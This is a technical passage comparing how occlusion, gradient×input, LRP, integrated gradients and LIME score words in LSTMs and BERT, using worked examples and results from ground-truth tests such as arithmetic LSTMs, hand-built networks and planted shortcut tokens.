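Researchers still disagree about what should replace a removed word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations substitute a token instead of deleting the word, to keep the length of the text stable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token and says this avoids the artificial signals that zeros can introduce. However, a mask token is neutral only if the model was trained to treat it that way, and Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, avoid mask tokens for models that predict the next word because masking made their outputs degenerate.

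The choice between deleting and replacing words can reverse a conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations of seven language models by keeping the top-scored 20% of tokens and either deleting the rest or replacing them with tokens from other texts. They then counted how often the explanation preserved the prediction better than a random choice of tokens. For one Llama model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention-based explanations beat random ones 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the figures for the same model were 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both. For an LSTM, a user can do something similar with little computation by scoring each word twice, once by replacing it with zeros and once by deleting it, and distrusting the words on which the two scores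 disagree.

A different check, used by Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, is to compare how often the model predicts each class before and after random parts of many inputs are blanked out. If blanking pushes predictions towards one class whatever the content, the blanks themselves are acting as evidence. They correct for this with a linear adjustment of the class scores, $Ws + b$, fitted so that altered inputs get the same class as the intact ones. On medical images, tables and questions, this often worked as well as retraining the model.

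The adjustment needs only the class scores, so it should be possible to apply it to an LSTM, although Sridhar and colleagues used a Llama model for their language tests. It may do little to change the ranking of words within one text, because adding a constant $b$ to the class scores of every altered text shifts all the occlusion scores by the same amount. Only the matrix $W$, which mixes the scores of different classes, can change the ranking.

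## Why the three methods give different scores for the same input

Gradient×input, LRP and occlusion agree exactly when the model is linear and a blank word is a row of zeros. Suppose a classifier ignores word order and adds up one contribution per word:

$$s_c = \sum_t w \cdot x_t$$

In a two-word text, "hate" contributes 3 and "interesting" contributes −1, so the class score for "very negative" is 2. The gradient for every word is $w$, so gradient×input gives "hate" a score of $w \cdot x_t = 3$. Occlusion replaces "hate" with zeros, which lowers the class score from 2 to −1, a drop of 3. LRP without a stabilizer gives "hate" 3/2 of the relevance of 2, which is also 3. Integrated gradients give 3 as well, because the gradient is the same everywhere on the path. Adding a bias would change the class score but none of these word scores.

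The gradient norm is the exception because every word in this model has the same gradient and therefore the same norm. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments that grow into a capital of $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ after ten years. The second has the larger gradient, so it is the better choice for an extra dollar. But if the original stakes were \$100,000 and \$1,000, the first investment produced \$105,000 of the final capital and the second \$10,000. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives those two amounts.

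Some trained networks come close to this ideal. When Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow feed-forward network on film reviews, all the methods they compared gave practically the same scores, and they concluded that each word contributed almost independently of its context. In an LSTM, the saturating units and the gates both make the methods disagree.

### One gradient, measured in different places

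Gradient×input is the first-order estimate of occlusion. Writing $H_t$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the class score with respect to one word's embedding,

$$s_c(x) - s_c(x_{\setminus t}) = G_t \cdot x_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_t^\top H_t\, x_t + \dots$$

Gradient×input keeps the first term and drops the rest. There is also an exact version, which Ancona and colleagues use to compare the methods:

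$$s_c(x) - s_c(x_{\setminus t}) = x_t \cdot \int_0^1 G_t(x_1, \dots, \alpha x_t, \dots, x_T)\, d\alpha$$

Occlusion, gradient×input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give scores equal to a word's embedding times a gradient, but they differ in where the gradient is measured. For occlusion, it is the average gradient as that word alone grows from zero to full strength and the others stay as they are. For integrated gradients, it is the average as all the words grow together. For gradient×input, it is the gradient at the end, where every word is at full strength.

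LRP partly fits this scheme too, because the epsilon rule replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the ratio $\tanh(z)/z$ is the average slope of tanh between 0 and $z$. LRP therefore also averages slopes, but separately at each unit.

### When LRP is the same as gradient×input

For a ReLU, the ratio of output to input equals the slope, because both are 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans et al., 2016) uses this to prove that LRP without a stabilizer gives the same scores as gradient×input if the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs and max pooling. The proof works backwards from the output. At each layer, the value of an active unit cancels the denominator of the LRP rule, leaving the weight times the input.

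*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also requires the network to have no biases, which is stricter than necessary. Kindermans and colleagues treat each bias as an input with the constant value 1. The biases then receive some of the relevance, but the words get the same scores from both methods.

Some papers state that LRP is equivalent to gradient × input without giving the conditions, and Arras and colleagues point out that the equivalence doesn't hold for LSTMs. At an input of 2, the slope of tanh is 0.071 but the ratio of its output to its input is 0.482, so LRP passes back almost seven times as much as the gradient does. Where a gate multiplies a signal, the gradient reaches both, while LRP's signal-take-all rule sends relevance only to the signal. The two methods could still give similar scores in an LSTM whose tanh units stay near zero and whose gates hardly respond to the words, but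 such a network would make little use of its gates and nonlinearity.

### Two words and a saturated unit

If a unit computes $y = \tanh(a + b)$ and two words contribute $a = b = 2$, the output is 0.9993. Each word's score is 2 times the slope that the method uses.

| Method | Where it measures the slope | Slope | Score of each word | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | at 4 | 0.00134 | 0.0027 | 0.0054 |
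| Occlusion | average from 2 to 4 | 0.01765 | 0.0353 | 0.0706 |
| LRP | average from 0 to 4 | 0.24983 | 0.4997 | 0.9993 |
| Integrated gradients | average from 0 to 4 | 0.24983 | 0.4997 | 0.9993 |

The occlusion score is 13 times the gradient×input score, and the LRP score is 14 times the occlusion score. Gradient×input is a poor estimate of the occlusion score here, and adding the second-order term only raises the estimate to 0.0080.

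Both words tie under every method, but adding a third word can make the rankings differ. If the third word contributes 0.1 to a separate tanh unit whose output the network adds to $y$, it scores about 0.1 with all four methods. It ranks first under gradient×input and occlusion but last under LRP and integrated gradients.

### A gate and a signal

Suppose one word sets a gate and another supplies the signal, so that $y = \sigma(a) \cdot \tanh(b)$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the gate is 0.881, the signal is 0.762 and the output is 0.6708.

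| Method | Gate word ($a$) | Signal word ($b$) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.1599 | 0.3699 | 0.5298 |
| Occlusion | 0.2900 | 0.6708 | 0.9608 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0 | 0.6708 | 0.6708 |
| LRP, half and half | 0.3354 | 0.3354 | 0.6708 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1450 | 0.5258 | 0.6708 |

Blanking the gate word sets $a$ to zero, which leaves the gate half open, and the output falls to 0.3808. Blanking the signal word removes the signal, so the output falls to zero. Occlusion and signal-take-all therefore agree on the signal word but disagree on the gate word.

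This time, three of the four methods that credit both words give the signal word the higher score, and the fourth, the half-and-half rule, gives both words the same score. The occlusion scores add up to far more than the output here, whereas in the saturation example they added up to far less.

### What the words do alone and together

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain such differences by splitting a network's output into effects that single words have on their own and joint effects that need several words. For two words and an output that is zero when both are blank, the joint effect is

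$$J = y(a, b) - y(a, 0) - y(0, b)$$

In the gate example, the gate word alone produces nothing because there is no signal to let through, while the signal word alone produces 0.3808 because the gate is half open by default. The remaining 0.2900 of the output is the joint effect of the two words. Occlusion assigns the full joint effect to each word, so its scores add up to 0.2900 more than the output. Integrated gradients assign half of it to each word, and signal-take-all assigns all of it to the signal word.

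In the saturation example, each word alone would produce an output of 0.9640. These outputs sum to 1.9281, almost twice the actual output, so the joint effect is −0.9287. Occlusion adds all of this effect to each word's score, leaving 0.0353 each, while integrated gradients add half to each. For the same reason, occlusion scores words that repeat each other too low and words that depend on each other too high.

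Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should give each word all of its own effect, give a joint effect only to the words involved, and distribute each joint effect exactly once. Occlusion fails the third requirement. Integrated gradients meet all three requirements, as does the Shapley value, which averages a word's effect over every possible order of adding the words to a blank text.

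In the gate example, the half-and-half LRP rule also fails the requirements, while signal-take-all meets them. Half-and-half gives the gate word 0.3354, which is more than the whole joint effect, so at least 0.0454 of that must be credit for what the signal word does alone. Signal-take-all meets the requirements even though it gives the gate word nothing, because they don't fix how the words should split a joint effect. For the same reason, they give no basis for choosing between signal-take-all and integrated gradients here. The analysis of LRP by Deng and colleagues covers only layers that apply an activation function to a weighted sum, so it doesn't settle how the rules behave across a whole LSTM.

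### Which scores add up to the output

Of the methods in the two tables, only LRP and integrated gradients produce scores that add up to the output. Their totals are equal here because the model has no biases and its output for a blank text is zero. In a trained LSTM the totals usually differ, because LRP divides up the whole class score, while integrated gradients divides up only the difference between that score and the baseline's score.

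Occlusion scores have no fixed total, and neither do gradient×input scores in an LSTM. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists gradient×input scores as summing to the class score only for linear models, but they also do so for ReLU networks without biases, where gradient×input coincides with LRP. Squared gradient norms sum to the squared length of the gradient for the whole text, which is not part of the class score.

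When scores add up to the output, each can be read as a word's share of it, such as 30%. But three rows of the gate table have the same sum and give the gate word different shares of it, namely zero, a half and about a fifth.

### Three things a person might want to know

Suppose the two words in the saturated unit are "superb" and "brilliant". Occlusion is the right method for testing whether the review would still count as positive without "superb", and its low score of 0.0353 is correct for that question.

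Explaining what the positive output is based on requires assigning each word a share of that output. The two words contribute equally to the same unit, so giving each half is hard to dispute. There is no such obvious way to divide the output between a gate and a signal. The choice of LRP rule determines whether opening a gate counts as contributing.

The gradient describes local sensitivity, meaning how the output would respond to a very small change in an embedding. Ancona and colleagues mention using it for adversarial perturbations, to search for the smallest input change that disrupts the output. Gradient×input is hard to match to a use, because in a saturated network it describes neither the effect of removing an input nor that input's share of the output.

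### When a disagreement is an error

The taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements to different choices about what to measure. Its example is the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where integrated gradients gives different scores for different baselines, each correct for its baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets a half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second changes along the path from the baseline to the point.

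Occlusion scores also depend on what replaces the word. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, notes that changing a single method's settings can produce disagreement, and that different baselines may suit different scientific questions. In the saturation example, if the replacement token contributes 1 to the unit instead of 0, each word's occlusion score falls from 0.0353 to 0.0043, while the LRP scores stay the same.

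According to the taxonomy, a disagreement between methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline, their path, their way of perturbing the input and their definition of a missing feature. Before reporting a disagreement, one should check that the methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, compare their baselines and definitions of absence, and measure how much of the gap comes from approximation, such as using too few integration steps. These checks are worthwhile because comparing one method's scores for the class probability with another's for the class score is not very useful.

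Differences between the scores seem to depend on the model as well as on the choice of methods. With a zero baseline, occlusion and integrated gradients agree on a linear model, so a gap between them shows that the model isn't linear on that text. For a two-word text, the words' joint effect is negative if the occlusion scores add up to less than the integrated gradients total, and positive if they add up to more. With many words, the joint effects can offset each other, so the sum is harder to interpret.

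And some disagreements do involve an error on any reading. A word that can't affect the output should get a score of zero, whether one is interested in sensitivity, removal or shares. The taxonomy warns that LRP can violate this. An invented network shows how:

$$y = b + \tanh(c) - 2\sigma(2c) + 1$$

The terms containing $c$ always add up to −1, which the constant cancels, so $y = b$ for any value of $c$ and the word behind $c$ has no effect. Gradient×input, occlusion and integrated gradients all give that word a score of zero. The epsilon rule gives it −1 and leaves +1 with the bias, so the total is still correct. Signal-take-all never sends relevance through a gate's sigmoid, so this failure can't occur at the gates of an LSTM.

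### What a faithfulness test can decide

Most faithfulness tests change the input and compare the resulting change in output with the scores. Ancona and colleagues define a strict version, Sensitivity-n, which requires that the scores of every set of $n$ inputs add up to the drop in output from removing that set. Occlusion passes for $n = 1$ by construction. Integrated gradients pass when $n$ covers the entire input. They prove that none of the methods they study passes for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly.

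Removing either word alone lowers the saturated unit's output by 0.0353, while removing both lowers it by 0.9993. No method can give each word a score equal to the effect of removing it alone and also make the two scores add up to the effect of removing both, because two scores of 0.0353 add up to only 0.0706.

Which method does best on a test can therefore depend on how often the test removes one word and how often it removes both, even when the network and the scores stay the same. Suppose a test measures the average squared difference between the drop that the scores predict and the actual drop. Occlusion has no error if the test only removes one word at a time, while LRP and integrated gradients have no error if it only removes both. In a mixture, occlusion has a lower error than LRP as long as fewer than one removal in five takes out both words, and LRP has the lower error above that.

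Ancona and colleagues saw something similar in a network with sigmoid units that recognises handwritten digits. They removed pixels one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. At first, removing pixels in the order ranked by occlusion changed the output faster. After about 20 pixels, the ranking from integrated gradients did better, presumably because many central pixels supported the same digit and mattered only as a group.

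A deletion test that specifies which removals count can still show that a method's scores mispredict the effect of deleting a word. For single removals from the saturated unit, gradient×input predicts a drop of 0.0027, but the actual drop is 0.0353. Signal-take-all predicts that removing the gate word will change nothing, but the output falls by 43%. The test can't settle whether the gate word deserves a share of the original output, because that is a matter of definition.

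## Tests on networks where the right answer is known

A deletion test compares scores with the effects of altering the input, so, like occlusion, it can mislead when the network has never seen inputs like the altered ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a task or a network so simple that they know beforehand which inputs matter.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. Each step of the sequence is a pair of entries. At two random steps the upper entry holds a number to use, an operand. At every other step the lower entry holds a filler number that the network should ignore:

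$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 & 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 0\\ 0.7 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.8 & 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The correct answer is 1.5 for addition and 0.3 for subtraction. Each network has 17 weights. The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps, and the test sequences had 13 or 14. Arras and colleagues kept 50 networks per task, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001. About half of the addition training runs and a third of the subtraction runs fell below that threshold.

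A faithful method should give each operand a score that varies with its value and give the fillers a score of zero. The correlation between an operand's score and its value should be 1, except for the second operand in subtraction, where it should be −1. The table shows the average correlations and the two operands' share of total absolute relevance.

| Method | Addition: first, second | Share on operands | Subtraction: first, second | Share on operands |
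|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.9% | −0.26, −0.50 | 49.4% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.95% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99.3% |
| LRP, half and half | 0.29, 0.51 | 54.1% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 18.1% | 0.03, −0.08 | 15.0% |
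| LRP, absolute value | 0.07, 0.12 | 18.0% | 0.01, −0.23 | 15.1% |

Arras and colleagues left out the squared gradient norm because it performed poorly. Four methods are nearly perfect on addition, but only gradient×input and signal-take-all LRP are also nearly perfect on subtraction. On subtraction, the proportional and absolute-value rules do no better than an even spread over all the steps, which would put about 15% of the relevance on the operands. These two rules give the forget gate a share of the relevance passing back through the memory, and part of that share goes to the filler at that step.

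### Why subtraction needs the gates

A network can add with constant gates, because the cell only has to accumulate the upper entries and ignore the lower ones. In subtraction, however, a number at step 5 counts as positive if the other operand comes later and as negative if it came earlier. A single unit with constant gates and a nearly linear tanh gives each step a fixed weight, so it can't change a number's sign based on where the other operand is.

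An invented solution shows what the gates can contribute. At a filler, the forget gate is open and the input gate is shut, so the memory stays as it is. At an operand the gates swap. The network then erases its memory and writes the old content back with the sign reversed, minus the new number. The first operand, 0.9, leaves −0.9 in memory, and the second, 0.6, turns this into 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. (In practice the network would scale everything down to keep the tanh nearly straight.)

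In this network, signal-take-all LRP assigns scores of 0.9 and −0.6 to the operands and zero to the fillers. These scores are exactly right, because the gates act only as switches and the candidate signal carries both numbers. Gradient×input gives the same scores, because gates at their extremes have almost no slope and so pass on almost no gradient.

Occlusion gives wrong scores because the fillers set the gates. If a blank leaves both gates half open, the network adds half of the old memory to half of its negative, which erases the memory. Blanking a filler between the operands therefore changes the output from 0.3 to −0.6, so the filler scores 0.9, the same as the first operand. Blanking the second operand changes the output to 0, so it scores 0.3 instead of −0.6.

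Arras and colleagues suggest a somewhat different cause, that the network was always trained with two operands and becomes unreliable when one is missing. That can't be the whole explanation, because blanking a filler leaves both operands in place, yet the fillers together received about three quarters of the occlusion relevance. The blank itself is a more likely cause, since every step in training had one nonzero entry and the pair (0, 0) never occurred. The blank was just as unfamiliar in the addition task but caused no problem there, presumably because addition didn't require the network's gates to react to anything.

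The trained networks might not subtract in the way described here, and their errors were smaller. The two operands' occlusion scores should sum to the output, but their sum differed from it with a mean squared error of 0.05. This is large relative to the answers, since a method that always gave the operands a total of zero would have an error of about 0.04.

For contextual decomposition, Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates make its linear approximation inaccurate.

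### How much passing proves

Arras and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on harder tasks. It is certainly not sufficient, because the answer is a linear function of the operands. Gradient×input is exact for linear functions, so the test hardly examines that method's main weakness.

The tasks also suit signal-take-all, which the same team had proposed. The addition task uses positive and negative numbers, and a gate can't store a sign, so the candidate signal has to carry the values. In their book chapter of the same year, Arras and colleagues note that gates might store the operands if all the numbers were positive. They also report that signal-take-all did worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM had more memory cells, and suspect that gates were storing operands in those larger networks. Its near-perfect scores therefore come from networks that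 satisfy its assumption that gates don't carry the values.

The word "necessary" is more debatable, because occlusion failed on a kind of input the network was never trained on. A sentiment classifier trained on phrases as well as sentences may handle a missing word better, so the failure on subtraction is a reason to doubt occlusion but doesn't establish how it behaves on text.

### LSTMs with hand-set weights

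Even a network with 17 weights can learn an unexpected solution. Hao avoided this problem by setting the weights of four networks by hand. The networks solve three tasks without error: counting letters, finding letters in a certain order (with two networks) and matching brackets.

Hao tested occlusion with zeros, gradient×input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, LRP with the signal-take-all rule, and a method Hao calls saliency. This saliency is the plain sum of the gradient's entries, and its failures don't carry over to the gradient norm.

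| Network | Expected heatmap | Occlusion | Summed gradient | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counter | a's and b's equal, with opposite signs | right signs, rarer letter weaker | all zero | as expected | as expected | zero for balanced beginnings |
| Letter order, with counters | every letter in a listed pair | as expected, but zero for repeated letters | higher towards the end | as expected, but zero for repeated letters | letters in the pairs | misses the first letter of a pair |
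| Letter order, with states | every letter in a listed pair | depends on what follows the blank | last letter only | last letter only | no clear pattern | last letter only |
| Brackets | last unclosed bracket strongest | inconsistent | all zero | all zero | all zero | right bracket strongest, others weaker |

For the network with states, the entries "last letter only" apply when the target class is the predicted one.

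### Counting letters

The counter has one cell, whose value goes up by 0.46 for each "a" and down by 0.46 for each "b". Its gates are fixed at almost exactly 1. The score for "more a's than b's" is the tanh of the cell's value, and the score for the other class is a constant. Every letter therefore correctly gets zero relevance for the other class's score, although the letters decide which class wins.

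Occlusion gives "a" and "b" scores of different sizes because of the tanh. For "aaabb" the cell ends at 0.46 and the class score is 0.43. Blanking an "a" lowers the class score to 0, so each "a" scores 0.43. Blanking a "b" raises it only to 0.73, because the tanh flattens as its input grows, so each "b" scores −0.30.

LRP fails more seriously. For "aabbb", it gives the final "b" the whole score of −0.43 and the first four letters nothing, because the epsilon rule sends relevance to the memory in proportion to its content and the cell is back at zero after "aabb". The string "bbbaa" contains the same letters and gives the same output, but the cell never returns to zero along the way. LRP therefore scores each "b" about −0.43 and each "a" about 0.43.

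The cause is partly numerical. When the memory is very small but not zero, LRP without a stabilizer would divide a tiny relevance by an equally tiny content and recover the letters' full scores. A stabilizer of 0.001 is much larger than that content, so it prevents this recovery. Hao checked the effect of saturation by moving the gates slightly away from 1, so that the counts no longer cancelled exactly. The test used 1,000 random strings, each with at least one prefix containing as many a's as b's.

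| Value of the gates | Average cell content at balance | Accuracy | Balanced beginnings left blank by LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.982 | −0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.998 | −0.0013 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.999 | −0.0005 | 100% | 22.0% |
| 1.000 | −0.00002 | 100% | 92.3% |

LRP became less reliable as the network counted more precisely. Contributions in trained text classifiers seldom cancel so exactly, but a review with as much praise as criticism could bring a cell's value close to zero halfway through.

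### One task solved in two ways

In the letter-order task, the network decides whether a string contains one of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc. The letters must appear in that order but needn't be adjacent, so "acb" counts as containing ab. Hao expects a heatmap to mark every letter that belongs to such a pair and no others.

The first network uses seven counters, four of which count the letters. The other three count each "b", "c" or "d" that completes a pair, and each has an input gate that stays closed until a suitable partner has appeared. The output depends only on these three. In "acb", the "a" opens the gate of a pair counter and the "b" adds to that counter. LRP assigns the "a" zero relevance because the signal-take-all rule gives none to gates, a problem that also appeared in the moneybag game.

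Occlusion finds both letters, since removing either one breaks the pair. A blank is harmless in this network because it writes nothing and the forget gates are fixed open.

Gradient×input also highlights the "a", but this depends heavily on the constant $u$, which controls the size of the counting step. Hao set $u$ to 0.7. Calculated from the published weights, the weighted input to the gate that the "a" opens is then about 4, where the sigmoid still has a little slope. The "a" scores about 0.24 and the "b" 0.31. With $u$ at 0.8, the gate's input is about 8 and the score of the "a" drops to 0.004, while the "b" stays at 0.30, even though both versions give "acb" the same class.

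For "aacb", occlusion and gradient×input both assign the two a's almost no relevance. Hao explains both results by the fact that removing one "a" leaves another to complete the pair. This accounts for the occlusion result, but the direct cause for gradient×input is saturation, because two a's push the gate's weighted input to about 34, where the sigmoid is flat.

The second network works as a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state with each letter. Each combination of state and latest letter has its own hidden unit. At every step the forget gate clears the cell, the candidate signal marks all units for the current letter, and the input gate lets through only the one that fits the previous state. All information about earlier letters therefore passes through the input gate.

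LRP and gradient saliency both fail on this design, tracing the output back no further than the last letter. LRP's signal-take-all rule assigns no relevance to the gate, and the gate is too saturated to pass on a gradient.

Along most of the path used by integrated gradients, the gradients are those of a network that ignores earlier letters, although the path starts where the gates are less saturated, which should help. The gates detect a previous state only if its hidden unit has a value above 0.5. For well over half of the path, the scaled-down letters don't produce such a value, so the network processes every letter as if it were the first. It then switches abruptly to its normal behaviour.

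Occlusion fails for a different reason. A zero vector sets the hidden state to zero, which the network reads as the starting state, so a blank makes it forget everything before that point. A letter gets a nonzero score when the string after it, taken alone, has a different class from the full string. For "aacb":

| Blanked letter | What the network still has | Contains a pair? | Occlusion score |
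|---|---|---|---|
| first a | acb | yes | zero |
| second a | cb | no | positive |
| c | b | no | positive |
| b | nothing | no | positive |

The "c" gets a positive score although it belongs to no pair. Deleting the letter and closing the gap would leave "aab", which still contains "ab", so the "c" would score zero. For "acb", deletion would mark exactly the "a" and the "b", as Hao expects. The error comes from the zero vector, and a method that actually removes letters would get this network right.

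Hao also ran a removal test on both networks. For each of 100 random strings, a program removed the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no pair was left. Any string of these letters is a valid input, so removing letters never produces an invalid one. The table lists the average percentage of letters removed, where lower is better.

| Method | Network with counters | Network with states |
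|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient×input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Summed gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Integrated gradients performed close to the best possible result on one network and close to a random ordering on the other, even though the two networks classify every string identically. Occlusion did better on the network with states than on the one with counters, although its heatmaps looked wrong on the network with states, so a heatmap with a misplaced highlight can evidently still rank useful letters first.

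### Brackets

The bracket network keeps unclosed brackets on a stack. For "[([]" the answer is ")", because "(" is the last bracket still open. Hao expects "(" to get the strongest score.

LRP does well here, even though the saturated tanh reduces all the gradient-based scores to zero. When a closing bracket arrives, the network finds the next item by computing a weighted sum of the rest of the stack, with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on, counting "(" as 1 and "[" as −1. The item with the largest weight always determines the sign of the sum. If the remaining stack is "( [ (", the sum is 1 − 2 + 4 = 3, and LRP divides the relevance into shares of 1/3, −2/3 and 4/3. The correct bracket gets the largest share, but the other two also get scores even though they can't change the prediction.

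Occlusion sometimes marks the right bracket, sometimes misses it and sometimes marks another one. Judging from the weights, this is probably because the forget gate removes an item from the stack at every step unless an opening bracket arrives, so a blank deletes an item much as a closing bracket would.

### Other defensible heatmaps

Hao concludes that all five methods fail. But the expected heatmaps are based on the tasks, and in several cases a method's heatmap differs from the expected one because the method measures something different.

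Hao expects both a's in "aacb" to get a score because both form a pair with the "b". Occlusion gives them zero because the network can in fact do without either one. The weaker scores for the rarer letter in the counting task also accurately measure how removing it changes the class score. Neither result shows that occlusion misdescribes the network.

A score of zero for the single "a" in "acb" is harder to defend. A reader who takes zero to mean "irrelevant" will be wrong, since removing the "a" changes the answer. One could say that LRP measures what each letter added to the pair counters, and the "a" added nothing. The same reading of zero would also be wrong for LRP and gradient×input on the network with states. In the counting task, LRP gives letters different scores depending on their order, although order doesn't affect the output.

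Hao deliberately made these networks extreme, using a constant of 50 to push the gates open or shut. A trained LSTM's gates may take values in between, where gradients don't vanish and blanking out an input disrupts the network less. But Hao cites earlier research in which trained LSTMs learned to use their cells as counters, so the counting networks are not far-fetched. In practice, someone with a trained classifier doesn't know which of these designs it resembles.

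### Planting a shortcut in real text

Bastings and colleagues used real texts and trained networks, and controlled only one thing that the network learned. They invented tokens absent from the data, inserted them into copies of some texts and set the labels according to these tokens. A network that learns this rule has a shortcut, meaning that it can get the answer without using the rest of the text.

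They used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the class. In the second, a token determines the class only if a particular context token also appears somewhere in the text. In the third, two tokens appear together and their order determines the class. Filippova and Ebert (2022), two members of the team, illustrate the ordered pair in a blog post about the study with "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes first. With only "zeroa" in it, the sentence keeps its positive label, and examples like this force the network to learn the combination.

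The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. The datasets were SST2, which has film-review sentences of about 20 tokens; IMDB, which has reviews about ten times as long; and Toxicity, which has Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The two models were BERT, a transformer, and a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer that weighs the hidden states from all positions. The attention layer gives each word a short route to the output, so the results may not hold for an LSTM that passes on only its final state.

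Two checks establish that the shortcut tokens should get the top scores. The network must get close to 100% accuracy on new texts that all contain the shortcut, which shows that it applies the rule. A network of the same design trained on the original data must get about 50% on those texts, which shows that the other words don't reveal the label. The LSTMs averaged 99.95% on the first check, and the models trained on the original data all got 50% on the second. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so the networks had also learned the real task.

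Precision is the fraction of top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, using the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others. Mean rank is the average number of tokens one must check, from the top of the ranking, to find the whole shortcut. If a method always ranks one token of a pair in the top two and the other much lower, its precision is 0.5, and the mean rank shows how far down the other token is.

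Bastings and colleagues did not test LRP, and their perturbation method was LIME rather than single-word occlusion. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, hides many random sets of words and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which words remain. A word's relevance score is its weight in that model, which reflects the word's effect averaged over many partly hidden versions of the text. Occlusion measures the effect once, with all the other words in place.

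The table gives precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. Integrated gradients uses the class score, with a baseline of zero for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT. LIME uses 3,000 altered texts and replaces hidden words with the unknown-word token.

| Model and method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient×input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |
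| LSTM, gradient norm (L2) | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.99, 0.67, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.66 |
| BERT, gradient×input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| BERT, gradient norm (L2) | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
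| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 | 0.69, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 |

### Two tokens that work together

On the LSTM, gradient×input found the single token every time in all three datasets, but its precision fell to 0.35 with a token in context on IMDB.

The ranks make that result look even worse. A reader would have to go 212 places down the gradient×input list to find both tokens, compared with 161 in a random order. Gradient×input must have pushed at least one of them towards the bottom, which suggests a negative score. The context token is more likely to be the one pushed down, because it appears with both classes and only makes the other token count. Bastings and colleagues don't break the ranks down by token, so this remains a guess.

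A context token supports neither class, and in some texts the prediction could survive without it because the review itself points to the same class as the shortcut. A low score for the token is arguably fair in those texts. It is hard to justify when the shortcut contradicts the original label, because the right answer then depends on the context token. Bastings and colleagues also ran a test using only texts of this second kind, and got very similar results.

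The gradient norm had a precision close to 0.5 for every two-token shortcut on the LSTM, which is consistent with it usually finding one token and missing the other. For the ordered pair on SST2, its mean rank was 15, hardly better than the 17 of a random order. On IMDB with a context token, however, its mean rank was 22, compared with 212 for gradient×input. For single tokens in Toxicity, its precision was only 0.37, but it still ranked the token near the top, with a mean rank of 2.

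Integrated gradients had a precision of 0.67 on the hardest LSTM case, against 0.35 for gradient×input, but were slightly worse on several others. LIME did about as well as integrated gradients on the hardest case. Its precision rose to 0.73 when it deleted the hidden words, the highest of any method on that case. That takes 3,000 runs of the network per text.

The order reverses on BERT. The gradient norm found nearly every shortcut, while gradient×input had a precision between 0.29 and 0.59. On SST2, gradient×input ranked the single planted token first in every text for the LSTM but in only 29% of texts for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. They trained one network per setting, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to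 explain a reversal on all three datasets.

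## Tests of where the highest-scored word falls

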